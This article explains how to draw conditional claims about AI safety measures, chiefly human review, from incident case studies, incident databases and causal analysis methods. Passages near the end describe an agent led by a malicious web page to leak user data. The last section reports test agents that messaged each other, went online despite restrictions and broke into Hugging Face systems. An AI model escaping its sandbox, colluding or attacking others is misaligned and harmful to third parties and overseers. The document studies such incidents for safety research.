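# Generalising from AI incident case studies: which safety measures work under which conditions

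## What a conditional regularity says about an AI safety measure

A case study of an AI incident explains how one system harmed people, and it usually ends with a recommendation. Generalising from such studies means working out whether a safety measure that looks right for one case would also work for other systems, in other organisations and in later years. The answer is more often a conditional regularity than a plain yes. A conditional regularity is a claim that a measure tends to produce a certain result, by a certain process, under certain conditions. Most methods for building and testing such claims come from programme evaluation and political science, where researchers have long had to learn from a few dissimilar cases.

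Human review requires a person to check an automated decision or action before it takes effect. How well it works depends heavily on the conditions. Two Australian inquiries into welfare automation reached seemingly contradictory findings about human review.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated a government programme that automatically raised debts against welfare recipients, and named the removal of "the human element" as a key factor in the harm. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*, the government had taken people out of an existing process to try to raise as many debts in a week as the department usually raised in a year. In a passage quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the commission described what remained as a set of business rules that could not depart from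 fixed actions. Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, said the key message was that there should have been a human in the loop.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) covers a scheme in which a human did take part. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) runs the framework, which requires job seekers to attend appointments and apply for jobs to keep their income support. When someone had repeatedly failed to do so, an officer at Services Australia, the agency that pays the benefits, considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the officer recorded that there was none, the software cancelled the payment at once. Until April 2022 the law required cancellation in these cases. Parliament then replaced "must" with "may", so someone now had to decide whether cancellation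 was appropriate. The agencies did not change the software or the procedure, and the officers never made that decision. By the time DEWR paused these cancellations in July 2024, 964 people had unlawfully lost their payments.

Both findings can be right. In Robodebt, the government had removed the people who might have caught a wrong debt. In the job-seeker scheme, an officer answered one question, and the software acted without waiting for an answer to the next. The scheme could fairly be said to have had no human review at all, since nobody reviewed the cancellation itself. Yet the agencies could have pointed to their officers and claimed that they already had human review, so the advice to "add human review" gives little guidance.

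It is also unclear whether an officer at the last step would have been enough. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how officers judged job seekers on minimal, generic records from the firms contracted to supervise them. In the examples the Ombudsman's staff reviewed, the result depended most on the job seeker's ability to argue their own case to a stranger.

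### The terms

An incident is an event that implicates an AI system in harm. Definitions differ on whether to include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts an event only if harm followed, whereas the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports, also includes "near harm". When a human reviewer stops a wrong penalty, the event is a near miss, so a study of incidents that uses the OECD definition would leave out cases where review worked.

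A case study is a detailed explanation of a single incident. A safety measure is anything people do to prevent or limit harm from a deployed system, whether technical, organisational or legal (evaluators say "intervention"). The context is the set of conditions that affect what the measure does when an organisation introduces it, such as whether an officer has the power to overrule the software. The mechanism is the process by which the measure produces its result, often a change in how people reason or act. For example, an officer might notice that a payslip contradicts the system's finding. The outcome is whatever follows, intended or not, so it includes longer waits for payment as well as fewer wrong penalties.

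A scope condition limits the cases in which a researcher asserts that a claim holds. If a researcher limits a claim about human review to welfare penalties, a failure of human review in a hospital does not refute it.

### The six parts

The full form of a conditional regularity is "for systems of kind S, in context C, measure I tends to produce outcome O through mechanism M, as observed over period T". Its core elements of context, mechanism and outcome come from realist evaluation, a school of programme evaluation. It is roughly as general as what the sociologist Robert Merton called middle-range theory.

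Between October 2013 and August 2015, the Unemployment Insurance Agency in the US state of Michigan used a computer program to identify benefit fraud and assess penalties. It later re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that claimants had not appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings the program had made alone, and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. The agency did not say how it had chosen which cases to refer, so the much lower reversal rate for investigated cases may be because those cases were stronger from the start.

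Even so, almost 10,000 findings that an investigator had handled were overturned on re-examination. An interim count in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) suggests a reason. It covers 6,872 reversals among cases with some staff involvement (a group that does not match the later one exactly). In 72 per cent of them, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter, which made it look as if the person had worked in weeks for which they claimed benefit. Another 15 per cent were reversed after staff reached the claimant and learned something new. An investigator who worked from the same averaged wages as the program was unlikely to catch the program's mistake.

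With this evidence and the Australian findings, one can draft a regularity:

> This regularity applies to systems that use administrative records to propose penalties against benefit claimants (S). Requiring an officer to decide each case before the penalty takes effect (I) tends to lower the share of wrong penalties (O) if the officer sees evidence that the system did not use and the software waits for the officer's decision (C). This happens because the officer compares the system's finding with that evidence and rejects the finding where the two conflict (M). This was observed in Michigan in 2013–2015 and in Australia in 2022–2024 (T).

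Nobody has tested this claim as a whole, so it is a draft to test against further cases. The Michigan figures are only weak evidence about the outcome because of the selection problem, and the Australian investigations are mostly evidence about what happens when the conditions in C are missing.

Removing the slots in turn shows why each is needed. Without S, the claim extends to kinds of software on which nobody has observed it. Applying it to AI is already a considerable stretch, because Robodebt, as Sun noted, was not technically an AI system. A program that averages wages makes the same mistake in thousands of files, so a reviewer who has understood it once can look for it again. The reviewer's job is harder with a language model, which may err differently in each file.

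Without C, what remains is the bare advice to add human review, which the job-seeker scheme followed on paper.

The description of the measure, I, has to be exact for a similar reason. The Michigan agency said its cases had "some level of staff involvement", which could mean that an investigator decided the case or that a clerk opened the file. If the description is vague, a researcher can choose whether to count the same incident for or against the measure.

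If a regularity doesn't state the outcome, O, readers will supply their own idea of what it means for review to work. A government that wants to raise a year's debts in a week will see review as a delay, but the person who receives a debt may value review most for that delay.

The mechanism, M, is the part that recommendations most often omit, and its absence is harder to notice. Suppose an agency introduces review and the number of wrong penalties falls. The reviewers may be catching errors, or they may be so slow that the agency issues fewer penalties of both kinds, right and wrong. Catching errors lowers the share of penalties that are wrong, whereas slowness lowers only the number, so comparing the share before and after review can distinguish the two explanations. If slowness caused the fall, the benefit will vanish as soon as the agency hires more reviewers.

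The job-seeker scheme shows what goes wrong when T is left out. The statement "If an officer has found no reasonable excuse, the software may lawfully cancel the payment" was true in March 2022 but false by the end of April, because the law had changed while the software and the officers' routine stayed the same.

### Laws, averages, best practices and single lessons

The words "tends to" distinguish a conditional regularity from a universal law. If a reviewer approved even one wrong penalty, the claim that human review always prevents wrong penalties would be false. A conditional regularity can be true despite occasional exceptions, but it should lose credibility each time the measure fails with all the stated conditions present. A researcher who finds several such failures ought to narrow the claim or give it up.

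An average effect is a different kind of quantity. Imagine 100 benefit offices of equal size, each of which wrongly penalises 40 of every 1,000 claimants. All of them introduce human review. In 50 offices the reviewers see payslips and can refuse a penalty, and the rate falls to 20. In the other 50 the reviewers see only the system's own summary, and the managers, who now trust the review to catch mistakes, stop telephoning claimants before penalising them. There the rate rises to 60. The average effect, in wrong penalties per 1,000 claimants, is

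(0.5 × −20) + (0.5 × +20) = 0.

An evaluator who reported only this figure would conclude that human review makes no difference, which is false in all 100 offices. If reviewers instead saw payslips in 80 offices and only a summary in 20, the average would be (0.8 × −20) + (0.2 × +20) = −12. Review would then appear to work, although its effect within each kind of office would be unchanged. A manager can't work out from the average what review would do in her own office. She needs to know whether reviewers there would see payslips or only a summary.

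Bennett (2022), in *Drawing Contingent Generalizations from Case Studies*, a chapter on research method, draws the same contrast. Statistical researchers commonly treat generalisation as estimating an average effect across a population, which assumes that the effect is constant from unit to unit. Case-study researchers tend to doubt that assumption. They ask under what conditions a mechanism has a positive effect, no effect or a negative one, and look for "contingent generalizations" that apply to the part of a population that shares a combination of features.

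Averages are still useful for setting policy. In Bennett's example, the finding that smoking raises the rate of lung cancer across large groups is reason enough for governments to discourage it, even though the finding cannot establish why any one smoker fell ill. Similarly, a legislator who must write one rule for all 100 offices and cannot tell them apart should care about the average, at least while the mix of offices stays the same.

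A best practice is an instruction, usually given without its context or time period. In DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the department undertakes to consider each job seeker's circumstances before it cuts a payment, and to remove automated decision-making during 2026 where the law requires. These commitments are hard to object to, but whether they will prevent wrong cancellations depends on matters they leave open, including whether officers will get better records than the ones the Ombudsman saw.

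A lesson about one case, if it errs, is too narrow. "The officers did not exercise their discretion because the software cancelled the payment as soon as they recorded a failure" explains the Australian cancellations well but does not cover Michigan. Extending it to other cases requires deciding which details matter there, and that is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

If a claim includes conditions, a defender of human review could explain away every failure by finding afterwards that some condition had been missing. No evidence could then count against the measure, which is a serious objection to including conditions at all. The remedy is to state the conditions in advance, in terms that an observer can check without knowing how the case turned out. For example, the condition could be that the officer had the claimant's weekly wage records, rather than that the officer reviewed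 the case properly, which people will judge by the result.

### Safeguards for current AI systems

Few conditional claims of this kind exist for the general-purpose AI systems now in use. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) concludes that current safeguards vary in effectiveness across deployment contexts, and that there are few shared metrics for their real-world performance. It cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls corresponded to real outcomes. The full report that followed (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the dilemma this creates for policymakers. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

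Developers have already adopted human review, among other measures, under this uncertainty. According to the November 2025 update, some now require users to confirm an AI agent's plan before the agent, a system that acts on the user's behalf, carries it out. In the draft regularity, I is much the same as in the welfare cases, but S and C have changed. The reviewer is a customer instead of an official, and the agent can act very fast in a complicated environment. The user may also have only the agent's own account to check the plan against, which would put her in much the same position as an investigator in Michigan with a file of averaged wages.

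## What incident records can and cannot show

Testing the draft regularity about human review requires more cases than Michigan and Australia, and public databases of AI incidents are the obvious place to look. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three of them and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. Comparing incidents where a person reviewed the decision with those where no one did would mislead, because the entries often leave out which safety measures were in place and the databases don't cover systems that caused no incidents.

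### How the databases collect and classify cases

Anyone can submit a published report, usually a news article in English, to the AI Incident Database (AIID) through a public web form. Editors decide whether to accept it and which event it belongs to. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that most submitters had sent one report, a handful had sent hundreds, and the most prolific were current or former editors. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reported that the database held more than 1,200 incidents in October 2025.

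The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository also takes submissions from the public. Its definition of an incident requires that the event "becomes public", so an error that a reviewer quietly corrects does not qualify. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor instead uses software to search the news for reports of AI harm and group them into events. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 9,001 incidents, 6,129 from the monitor and 2,872 from the AIID and AIAAIC together. They first had to check whether each of the monitor's entries involved actual harm and whether an AI system had contributed to it.

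The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies incidents with two schemes from the MIT AI Risk Repository. One classifies the cause by which entity was responsible, whether it acted intentionally, and when the problem arose. The other sorts incidents into seven domains and 24 subdomains of risk, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities.

The AIID hosts those schemes and others. One, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, covers what a system was for, what technology it used and what technical fault caused the harm. Annotators mark each answer as known or potential. Another, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, separates tangible from intangible harm. When the database held just over 750 incidents, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, counted only 214 with CSET labels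 and 188 with Goals, Methods, and Failures labels. Sidhu and colleagues report that no scheme yet covers the whole database.

They do not regard the variety of schemes as a fault, since one scheme can explain why an incident happened and another can describe the harm it did. But neither kind of label shows whether a safety measure was present. An annotator can establish that a wrong penalty came from bad data and caused financial loss without learning whether an officer ever saw the case.

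### What the law requires companies to report

Reporting duties could capture incidents that journalists miss. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the deadline is two days for a disruption of infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for everything else. A wrongful welfare penalty might count as a breach of fundamental rights, but not if an officer stopped it in time, because the definition covers only harm that has happened. The reports go to national authorities, not to the public.

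California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, so it won't cover systems such as Michigan's benefit fraud software. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or after the developer loses control of the model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This last category doesn't require anyone to have been hurt, so the law covers some events before any harm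 occurs. New York's RAISE Act has since adopted the same definition of a critical safety incident.

### What large studies have found

The organisation that runs a system usually knows best which safeguards it had, but it rarely describes them publicly. Richards and colleagues analysed the 962 incidents, with 4,743 attached reports, that the AIID held in March 2025. Its editors had begun tagging official responses from developers and deployers in 2023, hoping for the kind of detail that aviation investigators provide. They had tagged 163 reports across 48 incidents, but Richards and colleagues found that only five were official responses. Most of the others contained a company's answer to a journalist, or responses from victims, parents or legislators. The five official responses promised improvement without explaining what would change. One was Microsoft's post about Tay, a chatbot that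 had produced racist messages within a day of its release. The study coded developers, deployers, harmed groups and responses, but had no category for the safety measures in place.

Legal liability does not produce much more detail. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies' filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for the 1,901 incidents where a responsible company had filed both before and after the incident. They used language models to code the filings, and the main model's coding closely matched a human coder's on a sample of 100 incidents (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement). For half of the incidents (950), the company did not mention the type of risk either before or after. Companies themselves reported only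 33 of the incidents (1.7 per cent).

Filings covered the risk type in 67 per cent of system failures but in only 2 per cent of harms to society at large, such as damage to the supply of reliable information. The authors infer that companies disclose what could cost them money. Disclosure has improved: the share of incidents whose risk type never appeared fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. But this improvement does little to help the study of safety measures, because a match required only that a filing name a type of risk. A company can warn of errors in its AI agents without describing any safeguard against them. The study labelled each incident by risk, victim, origin of the harm and company responsible, but not by the safeguards in place.

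Two other studies concentrated on how harm comes about. Hoffmann, a researcher at CSET, derived six "mechanisms of harm" from more than 200 AIID incidents and then checked them against a random sample of 200. Three are intentional: systems designed to harm, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on systems. The unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", which occurs when a system works as intended in a setting it does not suit. AI failure was the most common, with 89 of the 200. (These are routes to harm, not mechanisms in the sense of the M in a conditional regularity.)

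A category for failures of oversight cannot serve as a record of human review. Hoffmann discusses COMPAS, a program that scored defendants on their risk of reoffending, as an AI failure because it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. Judges made the decisions, using the score as guidance, so anyone who counted only the oversight category would miss the human decision-maker in that case.

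*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) coded 1,331 reported incidents that involved children, 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor. Each incident was assigned one primary failure, the one closest to the harm. This was how people deployed or governed the system in 779 incidents, misuse in 297, the model's behaviour in 196, and the handling of private data in 59. Two annotators worked independently, then resolved their differences. Their agreement about failures on a sample of 150 incidents was only moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67. Researchers usually want more than 0.80 before they draw firm conclusions, and the paper calls these findings provisional.

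Coding an incident as a single type of failure can hide other failures that contributed to it. An AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues coded the case as a reliability failure. They noted that no human had to confirm the alarm before the armed response, but they did not count such contributing failures, so their totals do not show the lack of human review.

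### The missing denominator

Suppose that a database recorded human review reliably, and that 40 of its 50 incidents occurred in systems with human review and 10 in systems without. Whether that four-fifths share counts against review depends on how many systems use it. Suppose also that 1,000 organisations have deployed such a system, and that none has had more than one incident.

| Deployments with review | Deployments without review | Incident rate with review | Incident rate without review |
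|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 40/900 = 4.4% | 10/100 = 10% |
| 800 | 200 | 40/800 = 5% | 10/200 = 5% |
| 500 | 500 | 40/500 = 8% | 10/500 = 2% |

If 900 deployments use review, incidents are less than half as common with it as without. If 500 do, incidents are four times as common with review. The 50 incidents are the same throughout. If *p* is the share of deployments that use review, then the rate with review divided by the rate without is

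(40/10) × (1 − *p*)/*p*.

The database supplies only the incident counts, 40 with review and 10 without. The incident rate is lower with review if *p*, the share of all systems that had review, is greater than 0.8, but further incident reports would not reveal *p*.

Counting deployments may not be enough either, because some systems make far more decisions than others. In the last row of the table, if each system with review decides 10,000 cases a year and each system without review decides 1,000, there are 40 incidents in 5 million reviewed decisions, or 8 per million, and 10 incidents in 500,000 unreviewed ones, or 20 per million. The systems with review would then have four times as many incidents per deployment but less than half as many per decision.

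Even a correct rate would not prove that review caused the difference. Organisations may add reviewers to their most dangerous systems, which would make review look less effective than it is, or to their best-funded ones, which would make it look more effective.

### Unequal reporting

The calculation so far assumes that every incident reaches the database. Suppose instead that 80 per cent do from systems with human review, and 10 per cent from systems without it. With 500 deployments of each kind, the 40 recorded incidents with review imply 50 real ones, a rate of 10 per cent, and the 10 recorded incidents without review imply 100, a rate of 20 per cent. The recorded rates were 8 and 2 per cent, so unequal reporting has reversed the comparison even though the number of deployments was known. To correct for unequal reporting, the ratio above has to be multiplied by *r*₀/*r*₁, where *r*₁ is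 the share of incidents in systems with review that reach the database and *r*₀ is the same share for systems without review.

There is some reason to expect the two shares to differ, because a reviewer is well placed to notice errors and complain about them. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. An agency that introduces review might therefore see its recorded incidents rise while the real number falls. The bias could also run in the opposite direction if organisations treat a mistake that an employee approved as a staff matter and never describe it as an AI incident.

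### What never reaches the databases

When review works, there is usually nothing to report. The officer rejects the wrong penalty, and the claimant may never hear of it. The AIID includes near misses, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, but only if somebody publishes an account of them. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Cases enter the collection because harm occurred or nearly occurred, so successes are missing from it, a problem researchers call selection on the outcome. Readers therefore cannot tell from a collection of failed reviews whether review fails every time or once in 10,000 cases.

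The same difficulty applies to Jiao and colleagues' study of children. Model behaviour was the primary failure in only 196 of the 1,331 incidents. Models may be a small part of the problem, but the figure may also be low partly because filters inside the models stop a great deal of harmful output before any child sees it. Jiao and colleagues say that their counts describe what surfaces in public reporting, and they do not argue for abandoning safeguards in the model. A government would be making a mistake if it moved money away from model safeguards because of the low figure.

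Reliance on the media distorts the collection further. Hoffmann warns that it overrepresents events that attract attention or fit a current debate, and probably underrepresents integration harm. Dependence on a chatbot, for example, builds up in private over months and rarely produces a datable event for a newspaper to cover. Editors' interests also matter. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound, and suggested that this focus might reflect the small team of editors who had submitted many of the reports. One frequent contributor told them about stopping the search for articles on an incident when new ones added nothing or time ran out. A rising count may therefore reflect more reporting rather than more harm from AI, and a fall after a new safety measure would be just as hard to interpret.

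It is also unclear what counts as one incident. The AIID has separate entries for many Tesla crashes, but Paeth and colleagues describe another entry for a federal investigation that covers more than a dozen fatal accidents. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record that as one incident or as one for each family. Michigan's fraud program could likewise count as one incident or as more than 40,000, one for each reversed finding. The choice can change the result of a comparison. If 31 of the 40 incidents with human review came from one fault in one widely sold product, there would be only 10 distinct faults with review, the same number as without, and with 500 deployments of each kind the two rates would be equal.

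AIID editors have proposed calling an incident a "variant" if it has the same causes, type of harm and AI system as a known incident. Researchers could then count either every harmful event or every distinct fault, but published reports often lack the technical detail needed to tell one fault from another.

Incident records can also lack start dates. In the study of company filings, only 1,036 of the 1,901 incidents had one, so Allmendinger and colleagues had to use the date under which the database listed the incident for the other 865. If an agency introduced human review in the same year as that listed date, a researcher may be unable to tell whether the harm began before or after the change.

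### What the records are good for

Incident databases can show how failures happen even without a denominator. One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure is possible, and a designer who learns of it can guard against it. Hoffmann's examples of failed oversight illustrate this.

The company that ran a language test the UK government relied on for visa applicants used voice recognition to detect people who had sent someone else to sit it. Two staff members had to agree before declaring a flagged result invalid. Over three years the software flagged 97 per cent of recordings, a total that should have alarmed anyone who looked at it. The reviewers classified more than half of the flagged tests as invalid and the rest as questionable, and the government cancelled visas and began deportations. Hoffmann suggests that the reviewers trusted the software too much and started from its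 answer when forming their own.

NarxCare gives American doctors and pharmacists a score for each patient's risk of opioid misuse. Its provider says the score should only inform their decisions, but many states require doctors to consult the program before they prescribe controlled drugs, and in some states law enforcement can search the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear for their licences follow the score even if they distrust it, and patients in pain go without medicine. In partly automated cars, the problem is lack of time. US investigators found many crashes in which the system had returned control to the driver less than a second before impact.

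The draft regularity so far requires that the officer see independent evidence and that the software wait. These cases suggest also requiring that someone look at the total share of cases flagged and that reviewers not be punished for disagreeing. The cases can't show how often those conditions are missing or how much harm review prevents when they hold.

An incident report can suggest a mechanism, but confirming it takes evidence from inside the case. Hoffmann says only that the two biases were the likely cause of the visa failure, and it is unclear whether the reviewers were experts or had any training in comparing voices. Evidence from inside a case exists mainly where officials have investigated. Richards and colleagues point to a 2022 analysis of the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car, which identified 24 sources of risk, many of them organisational. Its author could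 work from regulators' published investigations, which most incidents in the AIID do not have.

### Reporting designs that would supply the missing information

Hoffmann wants lawmakers to make incident reporting mandatory. That would reduce the dependence on journalists, but if only serious harm had to be reported, the official register would still select cases by their outcome. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's template covers what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves definite root causes to a later report. The OECD's proposed framework covers the setting in more detail, including how autonomous the system was. To help researchers study safety measures, a form would need to record each measure in force on the day and whether it operated, failed or was bypassed. For human review, it would also need to record what the reviewer could see and whether the software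 waited for the reviewer's decision.

Near misses need a different kind of reporting system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines reporting in nine safety-critical industries in the United States. Wei and Heim found that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because people will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. The alternative is to run separate systems. The US Federal Aviation Administration keeps at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, from pilots to technicians. An equivalent for AI could let a benefits officer report a penalty she had stopped without exposing her agency to sanctions.

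Reports from several groups also help establish how much goes unreported. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft which estimated that 91 per cent reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports and added details to another 7 per cent that also came from other sources. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI incidents. To correct the comparison above, a researcher would need separate figures for systems with and without human review.

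Even a complete incident report cannot supply the denominator for an incident rate. That requires a register of systems in use, with each system's safety measures and the number of decisions it makes. The Commission's template has a field for a product's number in an EU database, so researchers could link incidents to this information if the database held it. For general-purpose models, the information would be hard to compile because the developer may not know which of its business customers have people checking the output.

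The task is easier within one organisation. A developer whose agent asks users to confirm its plans could log every plan, whether the user approved it, and what followed, although such logs raise privacy problems. Michigan's agency did something similar when it re-examined its fraud findings, including the correct ones. It could give separate reversal rates for findings that had gone to an investigator and those that had not because it knew the total for each group, which no public incident database could have provided.

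## Establishing what caused a single incident

If the explanation of a case is wrong, any generalisation drawn from it is likely to be wrong too. Suppose a reviewer approves a mistaken welfare penalty. If she never saw the claimant's payslips, the case suggests that reviewers need independent evidence. If she had the payslips but no time to read them, it suggests that reviewers need a manageable workload, and sending her more documents might make matters worse.

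### Process tracing

Process tracing is a method from political science for choosing between rival explanations of a case using evidence from inside it. The researcher writes down the explanations, works out what evidence she should find if each were true, and only then looks for it. She works in this order because someone who starts with the evidence can make nearly all of it fit the explanation she already prefers.

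Suppose explanation A is that the reviewer saw only the system's own summary, and explanation B is that she could open the payslips but had too little time. Evidence helps to choose between them only if it is more likely under one than under the other. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four types of test on this basis.

A straw-in-the-wind test shifts belief only slightly. For example, the reviewer's note might repeat the wording of the system's summary. That is a little more likely if she had nothing else to read, but people in a hurry also copy when they have other material available.

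An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain plausible. If A is true, the access log should not show that she opened the payslips. An entry showing that she did would almost rule out A. The absence of an entry would be only weak evidence for A, because a hurried reviewer might not have opened the payslips either.

Passing a smoking-gun test strongly confirms an explanation, but failing it weakens the explanation only slightly. An email in which the reviewer asks to see payslips and her manager refuses would nearly prove A. Its absence would be only weak evidence against A, because most reviewers would never write such an email.

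A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and rules out the other. Investigators could restore the review screen as it was that day and check whether it could display payslips.

The table compares the four tests, using invented probabilities and a starting belief of 50 per cent in each explanation.

| Test of A | Chance of the find if A is true | Chance of the find if B is true | Belief in A after the find | Belief in A after a search without the find |
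|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw-in-the-wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking-gun | 30% | 1% | 97% | 41% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |

The last two columns come from Bayes' rule, which in its odds form is

odds of A after the find = odds of A before × (chance of the find under A ÷ chance of the find under B).

Suppose the odds of A to B start at 1:1. A colleague tells investigators that nobody in the office could see payslips, a statement six times as likely under A as under B. The odds become 6:1, which makes the probability of A 6/7, or 86 per cent. Investigators then learn that a supervisor had told staff that week to clear a backlog, which is half as likely under A as under B. This halves the odds to 3:1 and lowers the probability of A to 75 per cent.

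Multiplying this way is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation. A second colleague's statement, also six times more likely under A, would take the odds from 6:1 to 36:1, or 97 per cent. If that colleague was repeating what the first had told her, the odds should stay at 6:1. The result also depends on the starting odds. An investigator who began at 1:4, because she knew that most reviewers in such agencies can open payslips, would end at 3:4, or 43 per cent, after the statement and the news of the backlog.

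Nobody can measure most of these ratios, so a figure such as 75 per cent looks more precise than the judgement behind it. Writing the numbers down helps mainly because a critic can then say which one she disputes. The method also works only if the true explanation is on the list. If the reviewer had refused the penalty and a software fault had issued it anyway, the calculation would still divide 100 per cent between two false explanations.

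### Evidence that one thing caused another

Process tracing helps an investigator weigh evidence but gives less help in deciding where to look for it. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has catalogued the kinds of evidence that can support causal claims about a single case. She rejects the common view that such claims require a comparison with similar cases in which the cause was absent. NASA's investigators concluded that a failed O-ring seal caused the Challenger disaster, and they did not need to compare Challenger with a shuttle whose seal was sound. A randomised trial, by contrast, can show that a measure helped some participants without showing which ones.

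Cartwright separates indirect evidence, which rules out other causes, from direct evidence about the causal process. For example, a Michigan claimant might earn $2,600 in four weeks of a 13-week quarter, claim benefit for the other nine, and receive a fraud penalty. Indirect evidence that the program's averaging of wages caused the penalty would include confirmation that her employer had reported her wages correctly and that nobody else had used her identity.

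Direct evidence comes in four kinds. First, the character of the effect should match the supposed cause. Averaging spreads the wages evenly at $200 a week, so the fraud finding ought to cover all nine weeks of benefit and list the same earnings for each. Second, there should be side effects, such as a record of $200 for each of the four weeks in which she actually earned $650. Third, the support factors, which are the other conditions the cause needs to work, must be present. The support factor here is uneven earnings, because averaging does no harm to somebody who earns the same every week. Fourth, investigators should find the intermediate steps, for instance a calculated weekly wage in the program's records that predates the fraud finding.

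A missing support factor rules out a proposed cause, as a failed hoop test does. If the claimant's wages had been perfectly even, averaging could not have caused her penalty. A researcher also needs support factors to fill the context slot of a conditional regularity, since the same cause will have no effect where they are missing. Cartwright adds that the value of evidence depends on how strongly it bears on the conclusion, how sure the investigator is of that connection, and how well established the evidence is.

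### Why the controls were inadequate

Averaging explains how Michigan's program made its mistakes, but not why the agency let them continue for almost two years. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed an accident analysis method called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) to answer such questions. She treats an accident as a failure to control a hazard and asks why each safety control was inadequate.

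The analyst first identifies the hazard and the constraint that should have held, such as "no cancellation without a lawful decision". She then draws the control structure, which includes everyone and everything that should have enforced the constraint, from software and officers up to managers and legislators. The drawing also shows the instructions passed down and the feedback passed up. For each part, she asks what the people there were responsible for, what they did, and why it seemed right to them given what they knew. She then looks for weaknesses that run through the whole structure, such as poor communication, and recommends changes.

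In the Australian job-seeker scheme, the officers followed the procedure they had, so a CAST analyst would spend little time on their conduct. The analyst would ask why the agencies did not change the software when the law changed, and why the department took more than two years to pause the cancellations.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, apply similar thinking to AI agents. They sort causes into three groups:

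- System factors stay the same from one use of the agent to the next. They include its training data, the learning method, the developer's standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to its tools.
- Contextual factors belong to a particular deployment, such as an unclear task, a tool with excessive access, or a web page that contains malicious instructions.
- Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. They are closest to the harm, but they arise from the other two groups.

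A single incident can involve a contextual factor, a system factor and a cognitive error. Suppose an agent reads a malicious web page and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The page is the contextual factor, the developer's failure to filter what the agent reads is the system factor, and the agent's treatment of the page as a command from its user is the cognitive error. Ezell and colleagues accept that the groups overlap because they want to find remedies for different people to apply. The developer can add a filter, and whoever deploys the agent can block known malicious sites.

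Investigators need different records for each group. For system factors, they need documentation of how the developer built the agent, and preferably access to the agent for experiments. For contextual factors, they need logs of the prompts and tool outputs, along with information about the tools. For cognitive errors, the most useful record is the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a task before it acts. Ezell and colleagues point out that public incident databases usually lack such sensitive material. If a user approved the agent's plan, investigators also need the plan exactly as the user saw it.

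### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 left records of all three kinds. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can attack a program through a specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work separately and without unrestricted access to the internet. Some of them found ways to leave messages for one another and to get online. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

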